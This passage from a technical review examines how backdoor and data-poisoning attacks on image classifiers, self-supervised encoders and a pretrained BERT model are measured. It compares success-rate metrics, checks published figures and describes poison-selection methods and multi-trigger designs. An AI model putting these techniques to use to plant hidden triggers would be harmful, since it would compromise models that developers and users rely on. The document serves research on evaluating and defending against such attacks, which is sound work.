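| ImageNet, 50 classes | Random | 62.60% | 82.00% | 82.61% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | Correct | 59.64% | 74.00% | 60.00% |

The two rates nearly coincide for random labels, but on ImageNet they are 14 points apart for correct labels. A short formula explains when this happens. Let $R_{\text{all}}$ be the all-input rate and $R_{\text{right}}$ the correct-first rate, and let $R_{\text{wrong}}$ be the share of initially misclassified inputs that are still wrong with the trigger. If all the scores come from the same test inputs, then

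$$R_{\text{all}} = A_p R_{\text{right}} + (1 - A_p) R_{\text{wrong}}.$$

In the example with 1,000 images, the all-input rate is $0.87 \times 0.333 + 0.13 \times 0.846 = 0.40$. The two rates are equal if, with the trigger present, the model is equally likely to be wrong about images it originally got right and images it originally got wrong. The all-input rate is higher if most of the original errors remain and the model still classifies many of the other images correctly. The gap can be large when clean accuracy is low, because the all-input rate then includes more of the original errors.

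The appendix to *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* contains a case in which the all-input rate (ASR-A) is nearly useless. The figures above for correct labels come from a method that designs the changes using images from a single class. When the researchers used images from all classes instead, the ImageNet model misclassified 42.03% of test images with the trigger and 41.36% without it (a clean accuracy of 58.64%). ASR-C was 21.27%, which is better evidence that the trigger had an effect.

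The paper's largest gap between ASR-A and ASR-C is for a targeted attack included for comparison. On ImageNet, its ASR-A was 30.00% and its ASR-C was 2.78%. These percentages fit a test on 50 images, the number the appendix gives for one class. The attack would then have succeeded on 15 of the 50 images, but on only 1 of the 36 that the model classified correctly without the trigger. The other 14 successes would be the 14 images that the model had already misclassified.

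The formula can also help find mistakes in published results. Since $R_{\text{wrong}}$ cannot be negative, $R_{\text{all}}$ must be at least $A_p R_{\text{right}}$. For one very small trigger on CIFAR-10, the appendix gives an ASR-A of 4.38% and an ASR-C of 15.00%. Both can be right only if the model correctly classified at most 29% of the test images without the trigger, but its clean accuracy was 87.34%. Swapping the two figures removes the conflict, so they are probably in the wrong columns.

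Li, Bai and colleagues test whether a suspect model was trained on the protected data by comparing the probability it gives to the true class with and without the trigger, which is a finer measure than whether its answer is right or wrong. They check whether the trigger lowers this probability by more than 0.25. In models trained on the CIFAR-10 data with random labels, it fell by 0.76 on average. They use only images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, and warn that the test may otherwise miss a stolen dataset when clean accuracy is low. When a model already misclassifies an image, it usually gives the true class a low probability, so the trigger cannot lower it much further.

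*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses only the correct-first rate, to leave out errors unrelated to the backdoor. It compares ordinary neural networks with DeepProbLog, which uses a neural network to recognise what is in an image and fixed logical rules to work out the answer. In one task, the network reads a handwritten digit and the rules add it to a number supplied separately. The attacker can put a trigger on the image but cannot change the rules or the other number.

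One attack, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, failed completely on this task, with a correct-first rate of 0%. The ordinary network's clean accuracy was 98.0%, so an attack that changed no right answers could still have had an all-input rate of up to 2%.

The difference is larger in a driving task, where the model judges whether to take each of four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and is right only if it gets all four correct. An attack that slightly warps the image had a correct-first rate of 44.1% on the ordinary network, whose clean accuracy was 83.5%, so about 37% of all test images went from right to wrong. The all-input rate would lie between 37% and 53%, depending on what happened to the images that were already wrong.

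The correct-first rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, because each model is scored on a different set of images. A poisoned model that got only a tenth of ordinary images right could still have a correct-first rate of 100%, even though its owner would easily notice that something was wrong. In a clothing task, one attack left DeepProbLog with an average clean accuracy of 82.7% and a standard deviation of 17.3 points over five runs, so the number of images used to calculate the rate must have varied a lot.

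Corallo and colleagues also show how much a backdoor's success rate can depend on accepting any wrong answer. On the addition task, they trained some backdoors to produce one chosen sum and others to produce the correct sum plus one. They scored the second group as untargeted, so any wrong sum counted as a success. With a small patch as the trigger, the targeted backdoors produced their chosen sum at most 10.1% of the time on DeepProbLog, against more than 99% on the ordinary network. The untargeted backdoors succeeded 92.6% of the time on DeepProbLog and 98.4% on the ordinary network.

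DeepProbLog's rules look like a strong defence when judged by the targeted rate, but they offer little protection on this task when judged by the untargeted rate. Suppose the trigger makes the network read every digit as 7. The answer is then 7 plus the other number, which matches any one chosen sum for at most one of the ten possible values of that number. But the answer is wrong whenever the digit was not a 7. If the image shows a 5 and the other number is 8, the correct sum is 13, and the system answers 15 without breaking any rule.

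### Names with opposite meanings

Results tables are easy to misread because researchers use similar names for scores that a successful attack raises and scores that it lowers. Gu and colleagues do this within one paper. In their random-label experiment, accuracy on images with the trigger is the share that the network classifies correctly, so 1.3% is a success for the attacker. For the experiment that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, they list 90.3% in a table of accuracies on images with the trigger. That figure is also a success for the attacker, because it is the share of stop signs that the network labelled as speed-limit signs.

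Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study FLIP, an attack that changes training labels but not the images. They report a "poison test accuracy" of 99.7% when the attacker changes 3% of the labels. This is the share of triggered images from one class that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, so a high value means the attack succeeded. A reader could mistake it for the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, in which case a high value would mean the attack failed. The shorter name "poison accuracy" is equally ambiguous.

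| Name | Used by | What it measures | Attacker wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy (BA) | Li, Bai and colleagues; Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* | Correct answers on ordinary inputs | High |
| Clean accuracy (CACC) | Fendley and colleagues | Correct answers on ordinary inputs | High |
| Backdoor set accuracy | Gu and colleagues, random labels on signs | Correct answers on triggered inputs | Low |
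| Error on backdoored images | Gu and colleagues, digits | Triggered inputs that do not get the attacker's label | Low |
| Poison test accuracy (PTA) | Dey and Islam | Triggered inputs of one class that go to the target class | High |
| ASR-A | Li, Bai and colleagues | Successes among all triggered inputs | High |
| ASR-C | Li, Bai and colleagues | Successes among inputs first classified correctly | High |

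The abbreviation "BA" stands for benign accuracy in both papers in the table, but it could also be read as "backdoor accuracy", and the attacker wants benign accuracy to be high and backdoor accuracy to be low. "ASR" is ambiguous too, since it can count either a chosen wrong answer or any wrong answer. A paper can avoid the confusion by stating which inputs it tests, which answers it counts, and whether a high figure favours the attacker.

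### Does unchanged clean accuracy mean that a backdoor is hidden?

Some researchers treat high clean accuracy as proof that an attack is stealthy. Fendley and colleagues note that this is one of several ways the literature uses "stealthiness." They list a separate category for how well the altered data or the poisoned model escapes detection by people or software.

Tajalli and colleagues measured how visible ten backdoor attacks are in the image, in the network's internal representation of it, and in the network's parameters. The attacks are targeted, but clean accuracy means the same thing for untargeted attacks. The results below are for five of the attacks on CIFAR-10, where a network without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 94.7%.

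| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Faintness of trigger (PSNR) | Separation of poisoned images | Response to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 94.5% | 100% | 25.8 | 0.507 | 3.90 |
| BppAttack | 94.4% | 99.8% | 40.5 | 0.500 | 8.50 |
| DFST | 95.0% | 100% | 14.0 | 0.519 | 6.41 |
| Grond | 94.7% | 92.9% | 30.7 | 0.435 | 2.43 |
| DFBA | 94.3% | 100% | 25.3 | (none) | 413 |

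PSNR is a standard measure of image distortion, and a higher value means a fainter trigger. Separation measures how clearly poisoned and ordinary images form two clusters inside the network. The last column measures how strongly the trigger changes the activity of the network's final convolutional layer. Lower values in the separation column and the last column mean a better-hidden backdoor. DFBA has no separation score because the attacker edits the network directly instead of poisoning training images.

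All five attacks leave clean accuracy within 0.4 points of that of the network without a backdoor, but the other measures vary widely. BppAttack has the faintest trigger, a slight reduction in the number of colours, yet its poisoned images separate from ordinary ones almost as clearly as those with a plain patch. DFST has the highest clean accuracy and the most visible trigger. DFBA concentrates the backdoor in a single channel of each layer, and the response to its trigger is about 50 times as strong as for any other attack in the table.

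A user would need to know the trigger to measure that response. However, the network's parameters alone are enough to calculate an upper limit on how strongly one channel can influence the layers after it, and this limit is 17.8 for DFBA and 6.09 for the network without a backdoor. Inspecting the parameters might therefore lead a user to suspect DFBA even though its clean accuracy would not.

An attack can also be well hidden in the data and still lower clean accuracy. Li, Bai and colleagues tested two watermarks, one with correct labels and one with random labels. The one with correct labels is harder to spot in the training data, because the changes are faint and every label matches its image. But it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points, compared with 1.9 for random labels, so someone who tests the finished model is more likely to notice it. Tajalli and colleagues found a similar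 drop on CIFAR-100, from 73.3% to 66.8%, with WaNet, which warps images so slightly that the change is hard to see.

A model with high clean accuracy would pass a user's check on similar ordinary inputs, provided the user's minimum is no higher than that accuracy. High clean accuracy also makes low triggered accuracy easier to interpret, because it means the model has not become bad at the task in general.

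Clean accuracy cannot show that a backdoor attack has succeeded. When Tajalli and colleagues tried BppAttack on a small vision transformer, clean accuracy was 79.29%, close to the 80.62% of the same network without a backdoor, but the trigger produced the attacker's class only 3.47% of the time. They warn against calling such an attack stealthy, because there is little to detect when the model never learned the backdoor.

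## Naming a pseudo-target class when the attacker had no labels

Low triggered accuracy means that the trigger usually causes a wrong answer, but the wrong answers could be spread across classes or all fall in one. Wang and colleagues' attacker has no labels and wants only high clean accuracy and low triggered accuracy. The researchers also measure how concentrated the wrong answers are, by treating the class that most triggered inputs fall into (the pseudo-target class) as if the attacker had been aiming at it. Their tables list the pseudo-target rate as attack success rate (ASR).

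### Choosing images to poison

The attacker may add a trigger to at most $M$ images and takes no part in training. Wang and colleagues poison 6% of CIFAR-10 with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and 0.6% of ImageNet-100 with a patch one-sixth as wide and as high as the image. Because the classes in each dataset are about equal in size, either budget would cover roughly three-fifths of one class. The attacker must fill the poison set with images of one class, so that the encoder associates the trigger with that class, but has no labels to identify them.

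The simplest method is to pick images at random, which serves as a baseline. The other two methods need an encoder to tell which images resemble one another. In Wang and colleagues' published code, the attacker first trains the encoder on the unaltered images, but an attacker could also download one.

The clustering method uses K-means, which sorts the representations into a set number of groups, each centered on its average. On CIFAR-10, the groups ranged from about 2,000 to more than 10,000 images, and the smaller ones tended to be purer. The attacker therefore takes the smallest group that contains at least $M$ images and picks $M$ of them at random. The attacker can choose the number of groups using the silhouette score, which measures how well images fit their own group compared with the next nearest. The score was highest at 11 groups, and the poison sets were about as pure with 11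 groups as with 10, the true number of classes.

Contrastive selection treats each image $x$ in turn as the centre of a possible poison set. Let $g(x)$ be the representation of $x$, $P_x$ the $M$ images most similar to it, and $N_x$ the next $M$. The score of $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_{x' \in P_x} g(x)\cdot g(x') \;-\; \sum_{x' \in N_x} g(x)\cdot g(x'),$$

where each product is larger when the two images are more alike. A high score means that $M$ images lie close to $x$ and the next $M$ lie much further away. The attacker poisons the set around the highest-scoring image. Wang and colleagues justify this with an argument from information theory. Poisoning gives every image a new property, the presence or absence of the trigger, and they argue that an encoder learns this property more easily when it goes together with what the image shows. With an encoder already trained, either method takes about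 ten seconds on one graphics card.

The victim trains a new encoder on the poisoned data using one of four self-supervised methods (SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL or Barlow Twins). All four compare altered copies of the same image, as described earlier, but only SimCLR and MoCo v2 also push the representations of different images apart.

### From a table of answers to a rate

The evaluator adds the trigger to every test image, runs the encoder and the probe, and counts the answers in each class. In the invented road-sign table from the first section, the model classified 30 of the 300 triggered signs as stop signs, 215 as speed-limit signs and 55 as warning signs. The pseudo-target class is the most common answer, "speed limit", with 215/300, or 71.7%, of the answers. But 85 of those 215 signs were speed-limit signs. Leaving out all 100 true speed-limit signs gives a rate of 130/200, or 65.0%.

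Wang and colleagues describe the pseudo-target class in their main text as the one that most triggered images go to, which could mean either calculation. Their appendix gives the formula for the second. For each class $c$,

$$R_c = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } y \neq c \text{ and } f(T(x)) = c}{\text{number of inputs with } y \neq c}, \qquad R = \max_c R_c,$$

and $R$ is the pseudo-target rate. For any one class, $R_c$ is the ordinary success rate of a targeted attack. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) defines that rate in the same way, leaving out test images that already belong to the target class. The difference is that a targeted attacker fixes $c$ before training, whereas here the evaluator picks the $c$ with the highest result.

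Four of the published rates, all for random selection, are too low to have been calculated as the largest class's share of all the answers. With $K$ classes, the shares add up to 100%, so the largest is at least $1/K$, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100. The four rates are 6.12% with BYOL and 9.02% with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, and 0.91% with MoCo v2 and 0.93% with Barlow Twins on ImageNet-100.

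They do fit the formula in the appendix. Let $E = 1 - A_{\text{trig}}$ be the share of triggered inputs that the model gets wrong. If the classes are equal in size, then

$$\frac{E}{K-1} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{K\,E}{K-1}.$$

The rate reaches its lower limit when the wrong answers are spread evenly over the classes, and its upper limit when they all fall into one. On CIFAR-10, the BYOL model misclassified 14.44% of triggered images and the MoCo v2 model 20.48%, so their rates could be as low as 1.6% and 2.3%. On ImageNet-100, the MoCo v2 and Barlow Twins models each misclassified about 32%, so their rates could be as low as 0.32%.

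The last digits of the figures also support the appendix. ImageNet-100 has 5,000 test images, so a percentage of the full test set must be a multiple of 0.02, and every accuracy in the ImageNet-100 results ends in an even digit. The pseudo-target rates include 0.91% and 1.17%, which are not multiples of 0.02. Removing the 50 images of one class leaves 4,950, and 45 and 58 out of 4,950 round to those two rates.

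The formula uses the class with the highest rate, so the low figures cannot be explained by the researchers having fixed the class in advance as the most common one in the poison set. Fixing it that way would nearly always have given the same class anyway, because the class with the highest rate was also the most common in the poison set in every experiment except those with random selection.

The lower limit also matters for judging a failed attack. Wang and colleagues equate a rate of around 10% on CIFAR-10 with random guessing. That is correct if the model responds to triggered images at random, but a model unaffected by the trigger would still classify most of them correctly. If it got 87% right and spread its errors evenly across the other classes, its rate would be about 1.4%. A rate of 10% may therefore mean that the trigger has caused some errors, or that the model confuses certain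 classes with or without it.

### The results, and an attacker who knows the labels

The table gives the results for SimCLR. In the rows marked "with labels", the researchers let the attacker use the true labels to fill the poison set with images of a single class, the one that clustering or contrastive selection had already found. The third column gives the share of the poison set that belongs to its most common class.

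| Images | How the attacker chose | Share from one class | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Pseudo-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 86.93% | 86.97% | 11.02% | 98.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | With labels, same class | 100% | 86.56% | 10.35% | 99.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 90.41% | 86.43% | 19.59% | 88.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | With labels, same class | 100% | 86.57% | 14.10% | 95.34% |
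| ImageNet-100 | Clustering | 94.30% | 62.16% | 34.74% | 40.30% |
| ImageNet-100 | With labels, same class | 100% | 61.80% | 30.38% | 53.53% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 99.72% | 61.48% | 19.34% | 74.46% |
| ImageNet-100 | With labels, same class | 100% | 61.60% | 18.62% | 74.99% |

The first row shows nearly the most damage an untargeted backdoor can do while sending its errors to one class. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, of which 9,000 lie outside the pseudo-target class. With the trigger added, the model assigned 8,892 of these to the pseudo-target class. It misclassified 8,898 triggered images in total, so only six errors went to other classes. Most of the 11% it still classified correctly belong to the pseudo-target class, so assigning them to that class is not an error.

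This also explains why triggered accuracy on CIFAR-10 would not fall to zero even if a backdoor sent every triggered image to one class. The ten classes are equal in size, so the tenth of the images that belong to that class would still be classified correctly, giving a triggered accuracy of 10%. Random wrong labels can push triggered accuracy lower, as in the road-sign network, where it was 1.3%.

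Wang and colleagues say that, for SimCLR, an attacker using contrastive selection comes within 1% of one with labels on both triggered accuracy and pseudo-target rate. This is true on ImageNet-100, where the differences are 0.72 and 0.53 points, but on CIFAR-10 they are 5.5 and 7.1 points. The attacker without labels still did a great deal of damage on CIFAR-10, but would have done more with them.

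The rows with labels suggest that the two methods' results also differ because some classes are easier to attack. On ImageNet-100, contrastive selection's rate is 34 points higher than clustering's. When the attacker knew the labels and poisoned the same two classes, the rates were still 21 points apart, although both poison sets were completely pure. If those runs are typical, more than half of contrastive selection's lead came from the class it happened to find, and the rest from finding a purer set. An attacker without labels has no obvious way to know which classes are easy to attack.

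Against the other three self-supervised methods, the rates on CIFAR-10 were lower, between about 20% and 62%. Contrastive selection did better on ImageNet-100, with rates from 50% to 74%, and it also reached 55% and 70% there against two newer methods, DINO and MoCo v3. When the attacker replaced the patch with a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into each whole poisoned CIFAR-10 image, the two selection methods still reached 71% and 74% against SimCLR.

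### How pure the poison set is

The share of the poison set that belongs to its most common true class is the class consistency rate (CCR). If $y_i$ is the true class of the $i$-th poisoned image,

$$\text{CCR} = \max_c \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c].$$

The evaluator calculates this measure from the true labels, which the attacker in the scenario does not have. It shows whether a selection method found what it was meant to find.

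Wang and colleagues also tested the two sums in the contrastive score separately. The first sum raises the score when images are close to the centre of the set, and the second lowers it when other images are close too. All of these attacks were on SimCLR.

| Images | Score used | CCR | Triggered accuracy | Pseudo-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Both sums | 90.41% | 19.59% | 88.21% |
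| CIFAR-10 | First sum only | 98.33% | 25.04% | 82.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Second sum only | 62.74% | 40.13% | 39.32% |
| ImageNet-100 | Both sums | 99.72% | 19.34% | 74.46% |
| ImageNet-100 | First sum only | 38.75% | 53.84% | 1.79% |
| ImageNet-100 | Second sum only | 44.44% | 44.54% | 3.31% |

Sets with a low CCR produced weak attacks. On ImageNet-100, both sets with a CCR under 50% had a pseudo-target rate below 10%. But among purer sets, a higher CCR did not mean a higher pseudo-target rate. On CIFAR-10, for example, using only the first sum raised CCR by 8 points but lowered the pseudo-target rate by 6 points.

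The researchers also tested poison images chosen with encoders trained by each of the four self-supervised methods, always attacking SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Seven of the eight poison sets had a CCR between 83% and 97.4%. Among these seven, the two sets with the highest success rates (98.80% and 97.24%) had CCRs of only 86.93% and 88.15%. The purest set, with a CCR of 97.37%, had a success rate of 92.5%. The eighth set had a CCR of 65.44% and a success rate of 59.16%.

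One reason is that different sets concentrate on different classes. Wang and colleagues compared the poison sets chosen with different encoders and found that some pairs shared up to 74% of their images and others shared none. Sets with a large overlap had the same most common class, while sets with no overlap had different ones. Two CCRs may therefore describe attacks on different classes, and the results with labels suggest that some classes are much easier to attack than others. CCR also counts only how many images belong to the class, not how typical they are of it.

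CCR also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the classes. Saha and colleagues attacked the full 1,000-class ImageNet by putting the trigger on a tenth of the images of each of ten kinds of cat, from Persian cats to snow leopards. The CCR of this poison set is only about 10%. Yet when they added the trigger to test images, five of the ten classes that gained the most false positives were kinds of cat, led by Egyptian cat (1,538 images), tabby cat (608) and tiger cat (561). The same poison set would have a CCR of 100% for a victim whose probe has a single class for cats.

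The pseudo-target rate would change in the same way. With 1,000 classes, it would count only predictions of "Egyptian cat", and the evaluator would need to add up the cat classes to see that the trigger makes the model predict cats.

### The bias of naming the class afterwards

The largest of several numbers is usually above their average, even when they differ only by chance. The random poison sets show this without any model being involved. On ImageNet-100, the average class makes up 1% of the data, but the CCR of the randomly chosen set was 1.71%. The set holds about 700 images, so one class supplied 12 of them instead of the expected 7. With a hundred classes, one was bound to come out well above average by chance.

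The same happens when an evaluator picks the class that a model predicts most often. Chance is only part of the reason, because models also assign hard-to-classify images to some classes more than others. Saha and colleagues provide an example in their results for clean models, which were trained without poison. Their clean BYOL model misclassified 2,327 of 5,000 ImageNet-100 images when the images carried one of the triggers. That is an average of 23 false positives per class (images wrongly assigned to that class), but the model assigned 126 images to "vacuum cleaner".

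Under the rule for pseudo-target classes, this clean model would have a rate of at least 126/4,950, or 2.5%, more than five times the average of 0.47%. The model also had 109 false positives for vacuum cleaners on ordinary images, so the trigger is not the main reason for the high rate. For tabby cats, the clean BYOL model had 2 false positives on images with that experiment's trigger.

A bias of a few points makes no difference to a rate of 74% or 98.8%, but it could account for all of a rate of 2% or 3% and part of a somewhat higher one. An evaluator can remove the part due to chance by naming the class from one half of the triggered test images and measuring the rate on the other half. However, a class like "vacuum cleaner" would be the most frequently predicted in both halves. To allow for that, the evaluator also needs a clean model's rate on triggered inputs. This rate should be measured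 for the class the clean model predicts most often, so that both rates are maxima.

### A class the attacker chose

When the target is chosen in advance, the score needs no such allowance for the choice of class. In their main experiments, Saha and colleagues drew ten target classes at random from ImageNet-100. For each class in turn, they put the trigger on half of its images, which made up 0.5% of the training set. They then counted how many test images with the trigger the clean and backdoored models each misclassified as that class. The results below are for BYOL, with a probe trained on 1% of the labelled images. The percentages are shares of the 4,950 test images from other classes.

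| Target class | Clean model | Backdoored model | Backdoored, as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas mask | 70 | 3,682 | 74.4% |
| Goose | 10 | 2,635 | 53.2% |
| Tabby cat | 2 | 1,869 | 37.8% |
| Pickup truck | 5 | 378 | 7.6% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 126 | 289 | 5.8% |

For geese, the attack raised false positives from 10 to 2,635. The researchers picked the class before training the model, so the result is evidence that an attacker with labels can steer triggered images towards a chosen class. A pseudo-target rate of 53.2% would be evidence only that the images had gone to some class.

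The gap between gas masks and vacuum cleaners also shows how much results can depend on the target, though each target had its own trigger, so the class may not be the only cause. An attacker without labels has to accept whichever class the selection finds, and might end up at either end of this range. The class also determines what the attack does, so two attacks with the same pseudo-target rate could have very different effects. A trigger that makes a car read every road sign as a stop sign would stop traffic, while one that makes it read every sign as a speed-limit sign would send cars through junctions.

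The class an attacker chooses does not always get the most false positives. On the full ImageNet, Saha and colleagues put the trigger on photographs of Rottweilers, and false positives for Rottweiler rose from 52 to 1,013. They list the five classes with the most false positives as Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. If the list is in descending order, an evaluator who named the class afterwards would have picked Doberman and reported a higher rate than the attacker achieved for Rottweiler.

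For their untargeted attack, they put the trigger on random images, name no class, and report only accuracy. They poisoned 5% of the images, ten times as many as in the targeted attack. Averaged over five triggers, the MoCo v2 model's accuracy on triggered images was 41.7%, against 46.6% for a clean model. One trigger lowered accuracy by 16 points, almost two-thirds of the total loss across the five, while another had no effect. They suggest that the model formed no strong link between the trigger and any category because the trigger appeared on so many different ones. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this, and a pseudo-target rate for the most damaging trigger would have been a useful test.

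### Finding out the target later

An attacker who cannot choose the pseudo-target class might still be able to predict it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it was the most common class in the poison set, except when they selected images at random. With everyday photographs, the attacker could look at the selected images and see that most of them show frogs, for example, then reject that set and look for one that shows something else. The assumption that the attacker cannot tell what the images show is much more realistic for electron-microscope images of cells than for CIFAR-10. Even an attacker who could tell what the images show would not know which classes the victim will use.

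Another way to find the class is to try the trigger on the finished system. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on language models built around this idea. The attacker publishes a backdoored version of a model such as BERT, which developers download and fine-tune for their own tasks. The attacker doesn't know what those tasks will be, so they can't choose a target label in advance.

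BERT adds a marker to the start of every text, and classifiers commonly take the model's output vector for that marker as their input. Shen and colleagues train the model to produce one fixed vector for the marker whenever the text contains the trigger. On texts without the trigger, they train it to keep its outputs close to those of a frozen copy of the original model, so it remains as useful as before.

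When a developer later fits a classifier on top, the class it assigns to the fixed vector depends on the developer's data, the random starting point and the course of the fine-tuning, so the attacker can learn the class only by testing the trigger on the deployed system. With a spam filter, for example, the attacker can use the trigger to get spam through only if the filter labels text containing it as legitimate. If the filter labels that text as spam, the trigger could still get legitimate messages blocked.

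Shen and colleagues regard an untargeted attack of this kind as straightforward, since the trigger causes an error on any text whose true class differs from the one the trigger leads to. To reach a particular class, they plant several triggers, each tied to a different vector, in the hope that one will lead there. Suppose six triggers each landed independently on one of ten equally likely classes. The chance that at least one landed on a given class would be $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47%. They arrange the vectors to make the triggers cover more classes than they would by chance.

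They also replace the usual success rate with two measures suited to text, where an attacker can insert the same trigger more than once. One is the number of insertions needed to cause a misclassification, and the other is the share of the text that the triggers take up.

In this attack, the attacker does name the class afterwards, by testing a trigger on a few texts to learn the class and then using the trigger on new ones. Splitting the test images in two, as suggested above, imitates this sequence. A high rate on the second half would show that someone with access to the victim's classifier could discover the pseudo-target class and then rely on it. It still would not show that the attacker could have picked the class, and an attacker with only one trigger has no choice of class.

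### When the victim has other classes, or none

Wang and colleagues do not report the pseudo-target rate when the encoder and the probe are trained on different classes. In one experiment, they poisoned an encoder with ImageNet-100 images and trained the probe on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 68.02% on clean images and 45.84% on triggered images. Saha and colleagues' method, which uses labels, gave 69.49% and 47.79%, so knowing the labels was no advantage in this test.

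Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) make the same switch in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. Their trigger is a faint pattern in the image's frequencies, and they normally measure how often it makes the classifier predict a class they chose. When they trained a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-100 and the classifier on CIFAR-10, they treated the attack as untargeted and reported only accuracy, which was 55.7% without the trigger and 20.5% with it.

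An evaluator can reasonably drop the success rate for a chosen class when the victim's classifier may not have that class, but could still calculate the pseudo-target rate for CIFAR-10's classes, because it does not depend on a choice made before training. From the accuracies alone, the limits given earlier put this rate between 6.0% and 60.2% for Wang and colleagues' encoder, and between 8.8% and 88.3% for the one trained on CIFAR-100. Triggered images might nearly all go to a single CIFAR-10 class, or be spread about equally across all ten.

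Some victim models have no probe. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that learn to sort unlabelled images into clusters. The clusters have no names, so the researchers compare them with the true classes using three standard scores, on which 100 means perfect agreement. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much an image's cluster reveals about its class. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the model keeps pairs of images from the same class together and pairs from different classes apart. Clustering accuracy is the percentage of images in the right cluster after each cluster is matched to one class.

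The researchers look for high scores on clean inputs and low scores on triggered ones, without naming a pseudo-target cluster. They also test a clean model on both. On STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, the trigger lowered the clean model's clustering accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 74.8% to 74.5%. When they poisoned 10% of the training images, the trigger lowered the resulting model's accuracy from 76.5% to 10.4%. The attacker in their scenario has no labels, but in this experiment the researchers used the true classes to give each class its own trigger. At test time, they put a trigger belonging to a different class on each image.

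Like the largest share of answers, clustering accuracy has a lower limit. Evaluators usually choose the pairing of clusters and classes that gives the highest accuracy, and with ten of each, the best pairing cannot score below 10%. Zhou and colleagues report 8.4% for triggered STL-10 images at a poison rate of 20%, so they cannot have chosen the best pairing for those images. They may have kept the best pairing for clean images, which would be sensible because a new pairing could hide an attack. If the trigger moved every cat into the dog cluster and every dog into the cat cluster, an evaluator who paired them again would swap the two names and see no drop in accuracy.

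The other scores at a poison rate of 10% suggest that something like this happened to part of the data. Clustering accuracy was about at chance, but NMI was still 43.6, compared with 68.5 on clean images. The triggered images' clusters therefore still contained a good deal of information about their true classes.

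## Whether the errors gather in one class or scatter

Triggered accuracy and the pseudo-target rate summarise the same table of answers, so each limits what the other can be. Suppose a share $p$ of the test inputs belongs to the pseudo-target class, and the model assigns a share $r$ of the other inputs to that class when they carry the trigger. Those answers are all wrong, and they make up $(1-p)r$ of the test set. Even if the model gets everything else right,

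$$A_{\text{trig}} \le 1-(1-p)r = p + (1-p)(1-r).$$

This is the earlier upper limit on the pseudo-target rate, solved for accuracy, and it also holds for classes of unequal size. Actual triggered accuracy falls below the limit by the share of test inputs that the model assigned to a wrong class other than the pseudo-target. In the invented road-sign table, a third of the signs are speed-limit signs and the pseudo-target rate is 65.0%, so triggered accuracy can be at most 56.7%. It is 40.0%, which is 16.7 points lower, because 50 of the 300 answers were wrong but were not "speed limit".

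Wang and colleagues' results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, where $p$ is 10%, come very close to the limit.

| How the attacker chose images | Pseudo-target rate | Limit on triggered accuracy | Reported triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 98.80% | 11.08% | 11.02% |
| With labels, same class | 99.60% | 10.36% | 10.35% |
| Contrastive | 88.21% | 20.61% | 19.59% |
| With labels, same class | 95.34% | 14.19% | 14.10% |

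In these four attacks almost every error went to one class, so the rate alone predicts the triggered accuracy to within about a point. This agreement also helps check that the two columns come from the same test. In other attacks the two scores are much less closely related.

### Three ideal attacks

Three ideal attacks on ten equally large classes show what each score can detect.

| What the model does with a triggered input | Triggered accuracy | Pseudo-target rate |
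|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same class | 10% | 100% |
| Picks one of the ten classes at random | 10% | 10% |
| Gives the class after the true one | 0% | 11.1% |

Triggered accuracy is the same for the first two attacks, although one gives the attacker complete control over the answer and the other gives none. Their pseudo-target rates differ clearly. The rate is nearly the same for random and next-class answers, because under the next-class attack each class receives the inputs of only one other class, a ninth of the inputs that could be wrongly assigned to it. Yet the next-class attack makes the model wrong every time, and an observer who knows the true class can predict every answer.

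Because of the limit above, triggered accuracy must be low when the pseudo-target rate is high, but it can be either high or low when the rate is low. Suppose the trigger's only effect is to make the model call every cat a dog. Triggered accuracy is then 90%, and the pseudo-target rate is 11.1%. The next-class attack has the same rate but a triggered accuracy of zero, so an evaluator who saw only the rate could not tell the two attacks apart.

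Reporting both scores solves that problem, but the scores can't distinguish the next-class attack from one that makes the model pick one of the nine wrong classes at random. Both attacks have a triggered accuracy of 0% and a pseudo-target rate of 11.1%. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at the answers for each true class separately.

### Two attacks that change places

The choice of score can also change which of two real attacks looks stronger, as it did when Wang and colleagues attacked encoders trained with Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming the rate excludes the pseudo-target class's own images, as their formula does.

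| How the attacker chose images | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Pseudo-target rate | Share of errors in the pseudo-target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 86.10% | 40.26% | 19.66% | 30% |
| Contrastive | 85.55% | 42.97% | 44.30% | 70% |

Clustering caused 271 more errors on the 10,000 test images, but contrastive selection sent more than twice as many images to its pseudo-target class, about 3,990 compared with 1,770. An attacker who wants the model to fail in any way would prefer clustering, although another training run might reverse its small lead of 2.7 points. Contrastive selection is clearly better for relying on one particular wrong answer, once the attacker has found out which it is.

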